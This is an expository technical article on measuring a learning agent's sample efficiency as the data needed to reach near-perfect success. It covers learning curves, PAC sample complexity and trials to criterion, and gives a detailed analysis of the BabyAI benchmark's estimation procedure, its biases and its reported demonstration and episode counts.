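# Measuring a learning agent by the data it needs to reach near-perfect performance

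## Learning curves, targets and the meaning of near-perfect success

The sample efficiency of a machine-learning system describes how much data it needs to learn a task. Researchers can measure it by giving every system the same amount of data and comparing their performance, or by setting a level of performance and counting the data each system needs to reach it. Psychologists used the second method to study human memory in the 1880s. The amount of data needed usually grows quickly, and becomes harder to measure, as the set level approaches perfection.

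A learning agent is a program that observes its surroundings, takes actions, and changes how it acts based on experience. An episode is one attempt at a task, ending in success or time-out, and the agent's success rate is the share of test episodes in which it completes the task within the allowed steps. A demonstration is a recorded episode in which a teacher, either a human or a program, completes the task. Imitation learning trains an agent to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. Reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error, using a number, called a reward signal, that reflects how well an attempt went. Both are commonly used for agents built on language models. In *Adaptation of Agentic AI*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) classify supervised fine-tuning as imitation learning on curated demonstrations, and note that reinforcement learning needs only a reward signal but is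 harder to keep stable.

The number of demonstrations, episodes, steps or actions that an agent uses before it reaches a stated target is its sample count, and lower is better. Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018), in *BabyAI*, applied this kind of count to general-purpose neural agents that followed instructions in a simulated grid of rooms, with a success rate of 99% as the target. (Their name for the count is "sample efficiency", which has the awkward result that a low sample efficiency is good.)

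### Two cuts through a learning curve

A learning curve plots performance against the amount of data used for training. For an agent learning to fetch objects, it might plot success rate against the number of demonstrations. After a handful of demonstrations, the agent almost never succeeds. Its success rate then climbs steeply to around 80 or 90%, and more slowly after that. Fixed-budget measurement cuts the curve vertically at a chosen amount of data, say 10,000 demonstrations, to find the success rate the agent reaches with that much data. Fixed-target measurement cuts the curve horizontally at a chosen success rate, say 99%, to find how many demonstrations the agent needs to reach it.

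Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, formally define a learner's learning curve as its expected error on new cases after training on n examples, averaged over the possible training sets of that size. If R(n) is this error, the sample count for a tolerated error ε is the smallest n at which R(n) ≤ ε. Viering and Loog distinguish the learning curve from the training curve, which plots performance against the number of passes or updates. Many papers also call the training curve a learning curve. An agent that trains on the same thousand demonstrations for a week moves along its training curve but stays at one point on its learning curve.

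The two cuts can rank learners differently because learning curves cross. Viering and Loog describe a comparison of logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with decision trees, a more flexible one, on 36 datasets. The curves crossed on 15 of them, with logistic regression ahead on small samples and the trees ahead on large ones. On those datasets, a vertical cut at a small budget would favour logistic regression, while a horizontal cut at a demanding target could favour the trees. Work on language-model agents also uses both cuts. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes efficiency both as effectiveness under a fixed cost budget and as cost at a comparable level of effectiveness. People disagree about which cut makes the better benchmark, notably those who compare optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights.

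Unlike a vertical cut, which always yields a number, a horizontal cut may yield none, because some training runs end before they reach the target. Experimenters repeat a run with new seeds, or random starting points, to see how much the result varies by chance. If one of these runs misses the target, they know only that the sample count exceeds the data used. A plain average over the runs then can't be calculated, though a median sometimes can.

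Averaging learning curves can be misleading even when every run succeeds. Suppose one learner jumps from 0 to 100% after 100 episodes and another does so after 10,000. Their average curve stays at 50% between those points and crosses 99% only at 10,000 episodes, but the average number of episodes they need is 5,050. The same problem occurs in research on animal learning. *Slow or sudden*, a review for neuroscientists, traces it to the 1930s and argues that group averages hide how much individuals vary in speed and how abruptly many animals go from novice to expert. The usual remedy is to measure how much data each learner needs to reach the target, then summarise those measurements.

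### Trials to criterion and sample complexity

Psychologists of learning call the horizontal cut "trials to criterion". The experimenter sets a standard and counts the trials a learner needs to meet it. Ebbinghaus reported such counts in *Memory* (1885), with himself as the only subject and one faultless recitation as the standard. Seven nonsense syllables took him a single reading, 12 took 16.6 repetitions, 16 took 30, 24 took 44 and 36 took 55. Stanzas of Byron's *Don Juan*, with 80 syllables each, took about eight. He estimated 70 to 80 for nonsense of that length, so meaning, rhythm, rhyme and a familiar language had reduced the count to roughly a tenth. The count can therefore depend as much on what a learner already knows as on how it learns. Ebbinghaus recited the same syllables he had studied, whereas tests of machine-learning agents normally use new cases. Researchers still use trials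 to criterion with animals. In *Information, certainty, and learning*, Harris and Gallistel (2026) compare their own rats with pigeons from older experiments, in which a bird met the criterion once it responded to a signal on three out of four consecutive trials.

In learning theory, the amount of data needed to reach a given level of performance is called the sample complexity, m(ε, δ). *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) defines it as the smallest number of random labelled examples with which some learning algorithm can, with probability at least 1 − δ, reach an error of at most ε. The guarantee has to hold for every distribution of the data and every target rule in a given family. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". "Probably" refers to δ, the allowed chance of failure, since an unlucky draw of examples can mislead any learner, and "approximately"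 refers to ε, the allowed error. For a finite family of |C| candidate rules that includes the right one, the lecture notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) give (1/ε)·ln(|C|/δ) as a sufficient number of examples for a learner that picks any rule consistent with the data. A rule with error above ε agrees with n random examples with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |C| such rules, so the chance that any of them agrees with all n examples is at most |C|·e^(−εn), and setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives the formula. With 1,000 candidates, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, 991 examples are enough. A million candidates raise the figure only to 1,682, while cutting ε to 0.001 multiplies it by ten.

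Learning by trial and error complicates the measurement, because the agent's own actions determine which data it sees. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much data such an agent must collect. His sample complexity of exploration, as *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* (2012) restates it, is the number of time steps at which the agent's current policy is worse than the best possible by more than ε, measured by expected future reward from the agent's current state. Such steps count whenever they occur, even after a million good ones, whereas a sample count of the BabyAI kind stops when the agent reaches the target. Theorists still use Kakade's definition; *EUBRL* (2025) uses it to bound the mistakes of a new algorithm guided by its own uncertainty.

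### Why the last few percent dominate the count

Suppose the error after n examples falls as a power law, a·n^(−β), where a sets the scale and β the steepness. Let n₁ be the number of examples at which the error is 10% and n₂ the number at which it is 1%. Dividing the error at n₁ by the error at n₂ gives (n₂/n₁)^β = 10, so n₂/n₁ = 10^(1/β), which depends on β but not on a.

| Exponent β | Data for 99% success, as a multiple of data for 90% | Data for 99% success, as a multiple of data for 98% |
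|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 4 |
| 0.35 | about 720 | about 7 |
| 0.25 | 10,000 | 16 |

At β = 0.5, an agent that needs a million demonstrations to reach 99% success reaches 90% after 10,000 and 98% after 250,000. The last percentage point takes three quarters of the data, so setting the target at 99% instead of 98% quadruples the sample count.

Theory gives reasons for the exponents 1 and 0.5. When the right rule is among the learner's candidates, Hanneke proved that the best achievable sample complexity grows in proportion to 1/ε (for a fixed family and fixed δ), which corresponds to β = 1. When the right rule may lie outside the family and the labels may be noisy, the classical guarantee grows as 1/ε², which corresponds to β = 0.5, where ε is now the error in excess of the best candidate's. Cases between these two are still being studied, including the one where labels follow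 a fixed rule outside the family. For that case, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) shows that sample complexity grows essentially as 1/ε if any two candidates disagree on only a bounded number of inputs. Earlier work had already shown that without such a bound it grows at least as fast as 1/ε².

These are worst-case results, and the curve for a particular task can fall much faster. Measured exponents for deep networks tend to be smaller than the theoretical ones. Viering and Loog cite one study across translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech that found values between 0.07 and 0.35, and another that found 0.3 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.07, reducing error from 10% to 1% would take more than 10¹⁴ times as much data, which is impractical. These figures are only a rough guide for agents, since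 some of them describe how well a model predicts text rather than how often it fails a task.

A power law is only one candidate for the shape of a learning curve. Many fits include a floor c, an error that no amount of data removes, so that the error is a·n^(−β) + c. With c at half a percent and β = 0.5, going from 10% to 1% error takes 361 times the data instead of 100, because the removable part of the error has to shrink from 9.5 points to 0.5. With c at 1% or above, no amount of data is enough to reach 99% success. On an exponential curve, a·e^(−bn), each tenfold cut in error takes the same additional amount of data, so a learner that starts from total failure needs only twice as much data for 99% as for 90%. Viering and Loog report a study of decision trees on 121 datasets in which one of the standard formulas fitted well in 86 cases; an exponential fitted best in 64 of these and a power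 law in 13. They regard the power law as no more than a good candidate, even for deep networks. The last few percent therefore often take most of the data, but not always. An experimenter who wants to know how much data 99% takes has to measure near 99%, because extrapolating from 90% would require knowing the shape of the curve in advance.

### Verifying a success rate near 100%

An experimenter can only estimate the true success rate from the successes in a number of test episodes. If the true rate is p and the n test episodes are independent, the standard error of the observed rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues used 512 episodes at each check. For p = 0.99, this gives √(0.99 × 0.01/512), or about 0.44 percentage points. The quantity of interest is the failure rate, and one standard error either side of 1% gives a range from 0.56% to 1.44%. Because the learning curve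 is flat near the top, a small error in the success rate becomes a large error in the sample count. Under a power law with β = 0.5, the amounts of data that correspond to those two failure rates differ by a factor of about 6.6.

Showing that an agent succeeds *at least* 99% of the time takes stronger evidence than estimating its success rate at 99%. An agent with a true rate of exactly 99% completes n test episodes without a failure with probability 0.99ⁿ, and an agent with a lower rate does so less often. If that probability is below 0.05, a series without failures supports, at the usual 95% confidence level, the conclusion that the agent's rate is above 99%. Solving 0.99ⁿ < 0.05 gives n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so the test requires 299 successes in a row. If one failure is allowed, the test requires 473 episodes, and if two are allowed, it requires 628. A test of 512 episodes can therefore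 support this conclusion only if the agent fails at most once, which means an observed success rate of at least 99.8%. For a threshold of 99.9%, the test requires 2,995 successes in a row.

The 299-episode test is so strict that an agent with a true success rate of exactly 99% fails it 95 times out of 100. An agent would need a true success rate of about 99.96% to pass nine times out of ten.

The number is nearly the same for learning. Hanneke quotes a lower bound on sample complexity of ((1 − ε)/ε)·ln(1/δ), which is about 297 examples for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The numbers are similar because something that happens once in a hundred cases can easily be missing from a couple of hundred examples, in which case a learner can't learn it and a tester can't catch it.

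Repeated checks introduce another error. An agent whose true success rate stays at 98% will score 99% or better on 512 episodes about 6% of the time. Over ten checks with fresh episodes, the chance of at least one passing score is about 44%. An experimenter who stops at the first passing score will therefore tend to record a sample count that is too low. In psychology, Bogartz (1965), in *The criterion method*, derived the distribution of trials to criterion for the extreme case of a subject that learns nothing, and tabulated how many trials an experimenter can run before a lucky pass becomes too likely. *Age affects procedural paired-associates learning in the grey mouse lemur (Microcebus murinus)* describes the effect in animals that had to make 80% correct choices in two consecutive sessions of 36 trials. Some passed before their performance had settled at that level, and the experimenters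 then trained seven of them to a criterion that covered 360 successive trials.

Longer windows and stricter rules are less likely to mistake luck for learning, but they take more trials to detect it. For one rat in Harris and Gallistel's experiment, the response to the signal rose permanently above the background rate on trial 52. The evidence for the difference reached odds of 4 to 1 on trial 63 and the conventional 5% significance level on trial 81. All three trials are defensible answers to when the rat learned, so a comparison between learners is fair only if the same rule applies to each.

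### Data, test episodes and computation

A sample count includes only the data the agent learns from, not the episodes used to test it. Fixed-target measurement uses many test episodes because the experimenter has to keep checking whether the agent has reached the target. If an agent learns from 100,000 episodes and is tested on 512 episodes after every 1,000, its sample count leaves out 51,200 test episodes. These take little time in a fast simulator, but when each attempt occupies a physical machine or a person, a test episode takes as long as a practice episode. If the developers use test results to choose the agent's settings, the test episodes also contribute to learning and are no longer separate from the learning data.

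Computation is a third measure, and it can rise as the amount of data falls. In their baseline runs, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues trained on a million demonstrations per task and went over them 20 or 40 times. Each extra pass added computation but no new data. The full set of experiments used between 20 and 50 graphics processors for two weeks, and preliminary work took at least as much computation again. Theorists also consider data and computation separately, calling a reinforcement-learning algorithm "efficient" only if both its sample complexity and its computation per step stay within a polynomial bound.

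Language-model agents do much of their computation after training, while working on tasks. Yang and colleagues divide this computation into the tokens (pieces of text) that the model generates and the overhead of calling tools, consulting a memory and retrying after failures. They also list "steps" among the resources an agent uses, but the word has several meanings. In reinforcement learning, a step is usually one action in the environment, so it measures data. In neural network training, it is one update of the weights, so it measures computation. In a test episode, it counts towards the time limit.

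## How BabyAI estimates the number of demonstrations needed for 99% success

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues built BabyAI to prepare for agents that people could teach in person. They expected that users would still want to adapt their assistants to their own needs, however good the technology became. A human teacher must supply every demonstration or reward by hand, so the amount of data an agent needs determines whether such teaching is practical. Experiments with real teachers would be slow and expensive, so BabyAI uses a program as the teacher. The researchers posted the paper in October 2018 and published it in 2019 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

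### A small world with a simulated teacher

The agent moves through MiniGrid, a two-dimensional grid of cells with walls, doors, keys, balls and boxes. It can turn, step forward, pick up and drop objects, and open doors. A key unlocks a door of the same colour. At each step the agent receives a written instruction and a view of the 7 × 7 block of cells in front of it. The rest of the grid is hidden, so the agent often has to search for an object and remember what it has seen.

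Measuring sample efficiency takes many training runs on different amounts of data, so the designers wanted a fast world. MiniGrid can produce more than 3,000 frames per second on a laptop. A three-dimensional world would look more like a home, but every run would take far more computation. MiniGrid's simplicity also limits what we can conclude from the number of demonstrations an agent needs. Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2020), in *BabyAI 1.1*, an update of the platform, acknowledge that the grid leaves out almost everything that makes real vision hard, such as changes in lighting and viewpoint.

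BabyAI's instructions are written in Baby Language, a small artificial subset of English with 2.48 × 10¹⁹ instructions. A description of an object has one of two articles, one of six colours or none, and one of four locations (such as "on your left") or none, which makes 2 × 7 × 5 = 70 descriptions for each type of object. Doors, balls, boxes and keys together have 280 descriptions, and 210 of these are for things the agent can carry. "Go to" works with all 280, "pick up" with the 210, "open" with the 70 for doors, and "put … next to …" with 210 × 280 = 58,800 pairs, for a total of 59,360 clauses. A phrase is one clause or two joined by "and", so there are 59,360 + 59,360² ≈ 3.52 × 10⁹ phrases. Joining two phrases with "then" or "after you" gives about 2 × (3.52 × 10⁹)² ≈ 2.48 × 10¹⁹ instructions.

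A million demonstrations would cover fewer than one in ten trillion of the possible instructions, so to follow the whole language, an agent has to learn how the words combine. The instructions also omit many of the necessary steps. An agent told to go to a ball may first have to find a key, unlock a door and move a box out of the way.

BabyAI has 19 levels of increasing difficulty. Each level randomly generates missions, which consist of a starting layout and an instruction. The easiest levels take place in one room and use a small part of the instruction language, while most of the harder ones use a 3 × 3 maze of rooms. Demonstrations average about 5 actions in the easiest level, GoToObj, and about 110 in GoToImpUnlock, where the agent may have to open a locked door that the instruction does not mention. The hardest level, BossLevel, uses the full language.

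The simulated teacher is a hand-written program that Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues call the bot. It has direct access to the structure of each instruction, so it does not have to interpret English. It keeps a stack of subgoals. If a locked door blocks the way to a ball, the bot adds "open the door" to the stack, then "fetch the key" above it, and returns to the ball after completing both. It can solve every level, and can either demonstrate a whole mission or suggest the next action from any position. Unlike a person, it always solves the same situation in the same way, so an agent might need a different number of demonstrations if a person gave them.

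Mila's *BabyAI 1.1* code repository has carried a notice since 2023 that it is not actively maintained and that its environments now belong to the Minigrid library. The bot has remained in use. Younis used it to record *optimal v0*, a public dataset of 1,000 demonstrations with 52,366 steps in total.

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues contrasted their approach with the bAbI tasks, an earlier test with a similar name. In *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015), Weston, Bordes and colleagues created 20 types of question about short artificial stories. For example, a system might have to say where a football is after the person carrying it has changed rooms. The system trains on 1,000 questions of one type and passes if it answers at least 95% of another 1,000 correctly. Weston and colleagues call both the 95% threshold and the number of training questions arbitrary. BabyAI instead measures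 how much data a general-purpose model needs to become nearly perfect.

Weston and colleagues also reported the fewest training questions one of their models needed to reach 95% accuracy, so the contrast is smaller than it sounds. The model needed between 100 and 1,000 questions for most tasks, 5,000 for listing objects and 10,000 for counting them, and it did not reach 95% on two tasks even with 10,000. They tested only a few dataset sizes and gave no error estimates, whereas BabyAI made the count its main result and reported an interval for it.

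### What solving a level means

An agent solves a BabyAI level if it succeeds at least 99% of the time within the step limit the designers set for that level. The sample count is the smallest number of demonstrations or episodes the agent needs to reach this rate.

The amount of data needed for 99% success is easier to find in reinforcement learning, where each episode adds new data and a single run shows how many episodes the agent needs. In imitation learning, a run on 10,000 demonstrations shows only how well an agent can do with 10,000, and testing 12,000 takes another run. Ideally, an experimenter would try many closely spaced dataset sizes, train several agents to completion at each one, and pick the smallest size at which their average success reached 99%. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues judged that this would take too much computation, so they designed an approximation.

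### From training runs to a credible interval

The procedure starts with three training runs on a million demonstrations each, which is treated as an unlimited supply. The experimenters test each agent at regular intervals on 512 episodes and smooth its score by averaging ten successive tests. The normal training time T is the average time the three runs take to reach a smoothed score above 99%. In *Scripts*, the guide to the platform's code, time means the number of training examples the agent has processed, including repeats, and the agent is tested after every 25,600 examples on the simple levels. If a million demonstrations are not enough to reach 99%, T is undefined and the procedure gives no estimate.

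The experimenters then train one agent at each of a series of smaller dataset sizes, each with a new seed. Each size is 2^0.2 times the previous one, an increase of about 15%, so five steps double the data. The example in *Scripts*, for the easy level GoToRedBallGrey, uses 16 runs to cover the range from 2¹² to 2¹⁵ demonstrations, or 4,096 to 32,768. Each run's score is the highest smoothed success rate it reached before time 2T. The experimenters discard scores below 95% because they want an accurate fit close to 99%.

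The remaining scores scatter around an unknown curve of success against data. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues estimate this curve with a Gaussian process, which does not require choosing a formula such as a power law. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves in which the heights at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. Heights at nearby points are strongly correlated, which makes the curves smooth. Fitting the process to the scores gives more weight to curves that pass near them. The likely curves stay close together where there are many runs and spread out where there are few, so the method gives a best estimate at every dataset size along with its uncertainty.

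Let k be the number of demonstrations and x = log₂ k, so that adding 1 to x doubles the data. The model for the score of a run is

s(k) = 99 + σ_f · f(x) + σ_ε · ε.

Here f is a Gaussian process with mean zero, in which the correlation between f(x) and f(x′) is exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), and ε is random noise that represents the chance variation in a single run. The length ℓ controls how quickly the curve can bend, σ_f controls how far it tends to be from 99, and σ_ε controls how widely runs scatter around it. The experimenters choose the values of these three constants that make the observed scores most probable. Without the noise term, the formula gives the average success rate over seeds, s̃(k).

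The quantity they want, k_min, is the smallest k at which s̃(k) reaches 99. They consider a fine grid of sizes k₁, k₂, k₃ and so on. The probability that k_min equals kᵢ is the probability that s̃ is below 99 at every grid size before kᵢ and at least 99 at kᵢ. One can picture this by drawing thousands of curves from the fitted process and noting where each first reaches 99. The published estimate is a 99% credible interval, a range that contains k_min with 99% probability if the model is right. (This 99% has nothing to do with the 99% success rate.)

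Because s̃ is an average, an agent trained on exactly k_min demonstrations may well miss the target. If runs are as likely to fall below the average as above it, about half of those with k_min demonstrations will miss.

### A numerical example

Suppose that six runs near the target give these invented scores:

| Demonstrations | log₂ of demonstrations | Best smoothed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 13.0 | 98.5% |
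| 9,410 | 13.2 | 98.9% |
| 10,809 | 13.4 | 98.8% |
| 12,417 | 13.6 | 99.2% |
| 14,263 | 13.8 | 99.1% |
| 16,384 | 14.0 | 99.5% |

Over such a short range, a Gaussian process can be almost straight, so an ordinary least-squares line can approximate it. The scores average 99.0% and rise by about 0.86 percentage points each time the data doubles. The line is therefore 99 + 0.86(x − 13.5), where x is the base-2 logarithm of the number of demonstrations. It crosses 99 at x = 13.5, or about 11,600 demonstrations.

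The scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of about 0.15 points. The line's height at its midpoint therefore has a standard error of 0.15/√6, or 0.06 points. A 99% interval extends 2.58 standard errors either way, about 0.15 points. Dividing by the slope of 0.86 points per doubling converts this to 0.18 doublings, so the interval for the count runs from about 10,200 to 13,100. If the curve were half as steep, the interval would be twice as wide in doublings.

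Pooling the runs makes the estimate much less dependent on any one of them. Taking the first run to reach 99% would give an estimate of 12,417 demonstrations. If the run on 9,410 demonstrations had scored 99.0% instead of 98.9%, that estimate would have dropped by a quarter, but the point where the line crosses 99% would have moved by less than 2%.

The interval is still too narrow because it assumes the scatter is known, but six runs give only a rough estimate of it. The standard correction widens the interval to about 9,300 to 14,500. BabyAI's estimator has the same weakness because it assumes the fitted values of ℓ, σ_f and σ_ε are exact, though this matters less with more runs.

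### Counting episodes in reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues track the online success rate, the share of the agent's training episodes that end in success. They smooth this rate, record how many episodes the agent has used when it first passes 99%, and repeat this for ten runs with different seeds. *Scripts* gives a smoothing window of 100 for most levels and 10 for GoToRedBallGrey. The rule needs no separate test episodes because the level generates a new mission for each training episode, so an agent can't pass by memorising old ones. However, an agent in training sometimes explores by trying actions it does not currently favour, which probably lowers its online success rate and makes it pass 99% slightly later.

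The demonstration count is the dataset size at which average success is 99%, while the episode count is the average of ten separate crossing points, which one slow run can dominate. For one version of their agent on GoToLocal, a single-room level, Hui and colleagues report a mean of 611,000 episodes with a standard deviation of 760,000. Nine runs near 370,000 and one near 2.8 million would produce those figures. A difference between the two counts can therefore reflect the choice of statistic as well as the way of learning.

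### Biases in the estimates

Using the best score of each run tends to make the demonstration count too low, because test scores fluctuate and the highest of several noisy scores is usually above the true success rate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) warns of this bias when the reported score is the maximum reached during training. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), a system in which language models write reinforcement-learning algorithms, shows the same effect when choosing among programs. Its developers retested the program with the highest score on each task, and the new scores were lower on seven of nine tasks, though mostly by a small amount.

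Smoothing limits how much BabyAI overstates an agent's success rate by taking the best score from each run. Near 99%, a score based on 5,120 independent episodes has a standard error of about 0.14 points. A run with 40 tests contains four non-overlapping windows of ten, and the best of four independent scores is, on average, about one standard error too high. An agent with a true failure rate of 1.15% would therefore appear to reach 99% success. If the failure rate falls with the inverse square root of the number of demonstrations, the estimate of how many are needed is about a quarter too low. Using the maximum is still defensible, because an agent that trains for too long on a small dataset can get worse, and a sensible teacher would keep the best version.

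Training only one agent per dataset size adds fairly little error, because success rates vary little between seeds. With the original agent, Hui and colleagues measured an average success rate of 97.8% on GoToLocal after 100,000 demonstrations, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points over ten seeds, and 99.6% after 500,000. Between those sizes, the success rate rises by about 0.8 points per doubling of the data, so a run that scores 0.3 points above average matches a typical run with 1.3 times the data. Averaging the five runs within a doubling cuts that factor to about 1.13. In reinforcement learning, a design with so few seeds would be much less reliable. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports 95% confidence intervals that average about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five.

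Pooling accounts for ordinary scatter but not for runs that fail outright, and the rule that discards scores below 95% removes those runs. Suppose that at some dataset size nine seeds in ten reach 99.5% and the tenth gets stuck at 60%. Average success is then about 95.6%, well below the 99% target. An experimenter who trains one agent will either see 99.5% or discard a failure, and in both cases will conclude that the dataset is large enough. Some BabyAI results vary this much. On PutNextLocal, where the agent must place one object beside another, one of Hui and colleagues' agents averaged 88.6% after 50,000 demonstrations, with a standard deviation of 11 points.

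Occasional failures also make averages over three runs, such as T, unreliable. In *RLDISCOVER*, runs on the MountainCar task either reached the goal or failed completely. Two of the first three runs of one program failed, which gave it an average score of −178.6. The same program averaged −144.9 over ten seeds.

The Gaussian process does not require success to rise with more data, which can also lower the estimate. A curve that reaches 99% at a small dataset size and then dips still counts as reaching the target there, so random fluctuations lower k_min. The model's prior mean is also set to 99, so far from any data the curves drift back towards 99, where each has an even chance of being above the target. A grid that started well below the smallest remaining run would therefore produce early crossings unsupported by data.

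A model that allowed only rising curves would avoid these errors, but it would also rule out real dips. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves for standard classification methods, contains more curves that get worse with additional data than was thought when an earlier version came out. Such dips seem less common in BabyAI. In Hui and colleagues' ten-seed averages for six levels and three versions of the agent, success never falls as the number of demonstrations grows, so assuming a rising curve would have been reasonable there.

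The time limit of 2T can instead make the estimate too high. It is based on agents trained with a million demonstrations, and an agent with barely enough data may need much longer to learn. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found that networks trained on small artificial datasets needed more and more optimisation as the datasets shrank. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) reports an example from modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. With the smallest sufficient dataset, the network reached 100% test accuracy after about 3,500 steps, compared with about 500 when it had plenty of data. Under BabyAI's rule, T would be 500 and the experimenter would stop at 1,000 steps, so the smallest sufficient dataset would look inadequate and the reported count would be too high. Problems of this kind are known for unusually long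 delays, so the sevenfold difference may not be typical.

A later result suggests that BabyAI's procedure overestimated at least one count. For GoToRedBallGrey, the 2019 credible interval was 8,431 to 12,430 demonstrations. Hui and colleagues trained ten agents of the original design on only 5,000 demonstrations, and they averaged 99.5% success with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The true k_min for those training conditions was therefore below 5,000, at least 40% under the lower end of the interval. Longer training is a plausible reason, although other details of the runs may have differed. Whatever the cause, it outweighed the biases that push the count down. Hui and colleagues also concluded that getting a sufficiently confident estimate from the Gaussian process would take too many runs to be feasible.

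The main danger in the reinforcement-learning rule is that repeated checks make a false crossing of the 99% threshold likely. If an agent's true success rate has levelled off at 98.5% and each smoothed score covers 1,000 episodes, the chance of at least one false crossing in ten separate windows is about 70%. With 10,000 episodes per window, a false crossing is very unlikely. The length of the smoothing window therefore affects the count, and the shorter window for GoToRedBallGrey gives less protection than the one used for the other levels.

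In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) measured the effect of luck in a similar gridworld. He trained 60 agents to pick up a red ball, then tested their saved weights three more times. He counted the task as learned once an agent succeeded in at least 75% of episodes in two consecutive tests. Randomness in the test episodes accounted for 76% of the variation between runs in this yes-or-no result. To detect a 10-point difference between two types of agent, an experimenter would need about a hundred pairs of runs using the yes-or-no result, but only about ten using the final success rate. His tests had 32 episodes each, so BabyAI's larger samples should be much less noisy. Retesting the saved agent on a few thousand new episodes after it crosses 99% would catch most false crossings, and would take little time in a simulator as fast as MiniGrid.

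## What the BabyAI counts showed and what they left out

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues published counts for six of BabyAI's 19 levels. Five of the six take place in a single room. In GoToRedBallGrey the agent has to reach a red ball among grey objects, and in GoToRedBall the other objects can have any colour. In GoToLocal the target object changes from mission to mission, so the agent has to use the instruction. PickupLoc adds instructions that describe objects by their location, and in PutNextLocal the agent has to place one object next to another. GoTo resembles GoToLocal but takes place in a maze of nine rooms.

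| Level | Demonstrations (thousands) | Reinforcement-learning episodes (thousands) | Average steps per demonstration | Steps in all demonstrations (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBallGrey | 8.4–12.4 | 15.9–17.4 | 5.8 | 0.06 |
| GoToRedBall | 50–62 | 261–334 | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| GoToLocal | 149–193 | 903–1,114 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| PickupLoc | 204–241 | 1,447–1,643 | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| PutNextLocal | 245–323 | 2,186–2,727 | 12.4 | 3.5 |
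| GoTo | 341–409 | 816–1,964 | 56.8 | 21 |

The demonstration ranges are credible intervals from the Gaussian process, and the episode ranges are 99% confidence intervals. Hui and colleagues measured the average lengths. The last column is each average length multiplied by the midpoint of the corresponding demonstration range.

Giving the other objects colours multiplies the number of demonstrations the agent needs by about 5 and the number of episodes by about 18, even though the route to the ball doesn't get longer. When the other objects are grey, the ball is the only red thing in the room, so the agent can identify it by colour alone. When there are also red keys and blue balls, it has to combine colour with shape.

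Reinforcement learning takes more data than imitation on every level, from 1.6 times as much on GoToRedBallGrey to nearly 9 times on PutNextLocal. A demonstration provides a correct action at every step, whereas an episode provides one number at the end, which is zero if the agent fails. The order of the levels by data needed also depends on the method, since GoTo takes the most demonstrations of the six but fewer episodes than PutNextLocal.

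The episode counts depend on training settings as well as on the agent's design. When Hui and colleagues retrained the original agent with ten seeds per level, four of the six averages were above the 2019 intervals. GoToLocal, for example, took 1.31 million episodes. An interval that reflects only the variation between seeds is therefore too narrow to predict what another laboratory would find.

These six levels are among the easier ones. With a million demonstrations, the 2019 agent reached 99% on 11 of the 19 levels. The other eight included PutNext, where it reached 98.8%, GoToImpUnlock (87.2%) and BossLevel (77%). For these eight, we know only that this agent, with this amount of training, needed more than a million demonstrations, so a list of counts leaves out the levels where it needed the most data.

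### Demonstrations or steps

GoTo, set in a maze, needs about 2.2 times as many demonstrations as GoToLocal, set in a single room, but about 25 times as many steps. Counting demonstrations understates the difference because a GoTo demonstration averages 57 steps and a GoToLocal demonstration averages 5. At the midpoints of the two ranges, GoTo takes 375,000 × 56.8 = 21.3 million steps and GoToLocal takes 171,000 × 5.04 = 0.86 million.

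The better unit depends on the work needed to collect the data. A teacher who steers the agent by hand spends time on every step, so counting steps makes sense. If the main work is preparing each room and thinking of an instruction, the number of demonstrations is a better measure of the teacher's effort. For the learner, 25 probably exaggerates the difference, because a long walk through empty rooms contains many similar steps, and a 57-step demonstration contains only one instruction to learn from.

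### Pretraining on another level

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues then tried three ways of teaching the agent with fewer demonstrations. In one, they trained it on an easier level, then repeated the estimation procedure on the target level, starting each run from the trained weights instead of random ones. Pretraining on GoToLocal cut the number of demonstrations needed for GoTo from 341,000–409,000 to 183,000–216,000.

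The lower figure includes only GoTo demonstrations. Solving GoToLocal takes another 149,000–193,000, which brings the total to roughly 332,000–409,000, almost the same as training on GoTo from scratch. If pretraining used the full million GoToLocal demonstrations, the total was about 1.2 million.

Pretraining still saves data when the data is counted in steps, because GoToLocal demonstrations are so short. Training from scratch takes about 21.3 million steps. With pretraining, the agent needs 11.3 million steps of GoTo and 0.9 million of GoToLocal, 43% less in total. Even with a million GoToLocal demonstrations, pretraining would save 23%. The extra data for pretraining also matters less if the same saved network is the starting point for several target levels.

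Pretraining on GoToObjMaze, by contrast, raised the count for GoTo to 444,000–602,000, about 40% more than with no pretraining. Including the GoToObjMaze demonstrations would raise it further. Although GoToObjMaze uses the same kind of maze as GoTo, it contains only one object, so an agent can succeed by finding that object and ignoring the instruction. A network trained this way may have to unlearn the habit in GoTo, where the maze contains other objects. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

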